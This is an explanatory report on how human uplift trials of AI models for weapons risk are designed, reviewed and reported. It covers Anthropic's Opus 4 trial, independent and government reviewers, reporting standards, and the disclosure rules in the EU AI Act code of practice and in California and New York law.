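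For Opus 4, cheating could have changed whether the result exceeded the limit. The ratio divides by the control group's score, so control participants who secretly used a chatbot would have made Claude look less helpful. Anthropic does not say where participants worked or whether anyone watched them. It said it aimed to measure success against the tools available in 2023, but by 2025 an ordinary web search could include AI-written answers. If the control group saw them, the trial understated uplift relative to that 2023 baseline.

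#### Models that change during a study

Outside researchers often cannot stop a developer from updating a model halfway through their study. According to Paskov and colleagues, the damage depends on who gets the update. If some participants use the old version while others use the new one, the team can no longer tell what caused a difference in their scores. If everyone switches at once, the comparison with the control group may still be valid, but the result describes a changing product rather than a particular model. Longer studies are more exposed to this problem.

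Interviewees wanted developers to label versions clearly and, for a sensitive model, to let researchers use a fixed copy inside a secure facility.

Developers control their own models, so they can avoid updating them during a trial. But they often have to start testing before a model is finished. Anthropic's participants used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released, and the specialists who rated Mythos 5.1 also generally used an earlier version. Such trials can understate what the final model can do. Anthropic considered the early version of Mythos 5.1 representative, but outsiders cannot check this.

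#### Narrow questions and broad conclusions

Practitioners also warned against reading too much into a single result. One noted that a study cannot measure anything unless it restricts how participants may carry out an attack, so a finding of no uplift for one method does not rule out uplift for others. The same person distinguished how well people use a model now from how well they will use it after years of practice. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the second, which a trial with today's novices does not measure.

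A developer could bring a trial closer to that future by first training participants on harmless tasks and then keeping the session with dangerous material short.

### Vetted reviewers and government testers

The practitioners proposed advisory boards and several levels of access for studies with security or commercial secrets. A board of scientists and security experts would independently review the information hazards. The public would get enough to interpret the result, and vetted readers would get the rest. Paskov and colleagues frame the decision as how much detail each audience needs, which is more useful than choosing between full openness and full secrecy.

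For the Opus 4 trial, two or three vetted reviewers could read the rubric and a sample of plans with the group labels removed. They could check whether the rubric rewarded fluent writing, regrade some plans, and publish a short statement of what they examined and whether they agreed with the result. They could also review Deloitte's changes to its rubric between rounds of testing, which affect comparisons with earlier models. Each reviewer adds some risk of a leak, but a few add much less than the trial's participants already did.

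The reviewers need to be independent as well as vetted. Anthropic shares its complete assessment with the outside partners who test its models before release, but it chooses those partners, and the public does not learn whether they agreed with its interpretation of the uplift trial's results. For a review to reassure the public, someone other than the developer should appoint the reviewers, and the reviewers should be free to publish any disagreement.

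Government testers have the clearances and threat intelligence that private reviewers lack. For nuclear and radiological risks, Anthropic relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency tests the models but gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", so Anthropic cannot examine the full evidence about its own models. Anthropic does not publish the results. The law on nuclear secrets may make this secrecy unavoidable, but the agency could still announce whether a model had passed and who had reviewed the test.

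Governments have often depended on developers' goodwill for access to models. Anthropic describes its testing with the American and British institutes as voluntary collaboration. A company that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions could decline to work with that evaluator on its next model, unless a law or contract prevents this.

### Reporting standards for human trials

Shared reporting standards would help readers even without access to secret material. One such standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, though Gupta and colleagues note that no single model report satisfied its criteria. STREAM includes advice on human uplift studies but explicitly excludes them from the standard itself, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. A developer could therefore meet every STREAM criterion without mentioning participants' consent.

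*Principles and Guidelines* partly fills the gap by defining four levels of transparency. At the first, researchers disclose which open-science practices they followed. At the second, they share the materials. At the third, an independent party verifies that the claims are true and complete. At the fourth, others repeat the analysis or the study. Researchers should make weaker claims if outsiders can verify less.

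The first three levels are cumulative, so a weapons study team that cannot share its rubric openly would stay at the first level even if an independent auditor had checked everything. It would make more sense to let such a team skip public sharing and earn the third level through a confidential audit.

The guidelines also include a template for stating a result, which covers the population, the task, the kind of AI access, the estimated effect with its confidence interval, the comparison and the period. For Opus 4, readers could fill in the task, the access, the gain of 38 percentage points, the internet comparison and the two-day period, but not the confidence interval or anything about the population except that they were novices. The developer could add both details in one sentence without revealing anything about weapons.

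The guidelines are new, and nobody has shown that following them improves studies. They also focus on whether a result is credible, so a weapons trial would need an additional section on ethics review, consent, screening and security.

### What the law requires developers to publish

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Developers can use the accompanying voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code lists human uplift studies among several suitable evaluation methods but does not require one for every model.

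Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model's risks, normally before releasing it. They publish a summary only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove material that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The summary need only describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level, so it could leave out a trial's sample size and margins of error.

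Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But developers decide which tests to run, and a summary as brief as Anthropic's account of Opus 4 would probably satisfy the Act.

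The California law handles secrecy better than the EU code. A developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years. A company could easily justify removing a rubric, but would struggle to justify removing the number of participants.

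New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires public reporting of safety evaluations, as Paskov and colleagues note. Anthropic has written a single compliance framework for the laws that apply to it, including California's Act and the EU code, so the strictest rule may shape what it publishes everywhere.

The EU code and California's law address the danger a model poses to the public. Neither specifically requires a developer to report whether an ethics board reviewed a trial, what participants agreed to or how the company screened them. The Common Rule normally doesn't apply to privately funded trials, so a developer can meet all its reporting duties without telling anyone how it protected participants.
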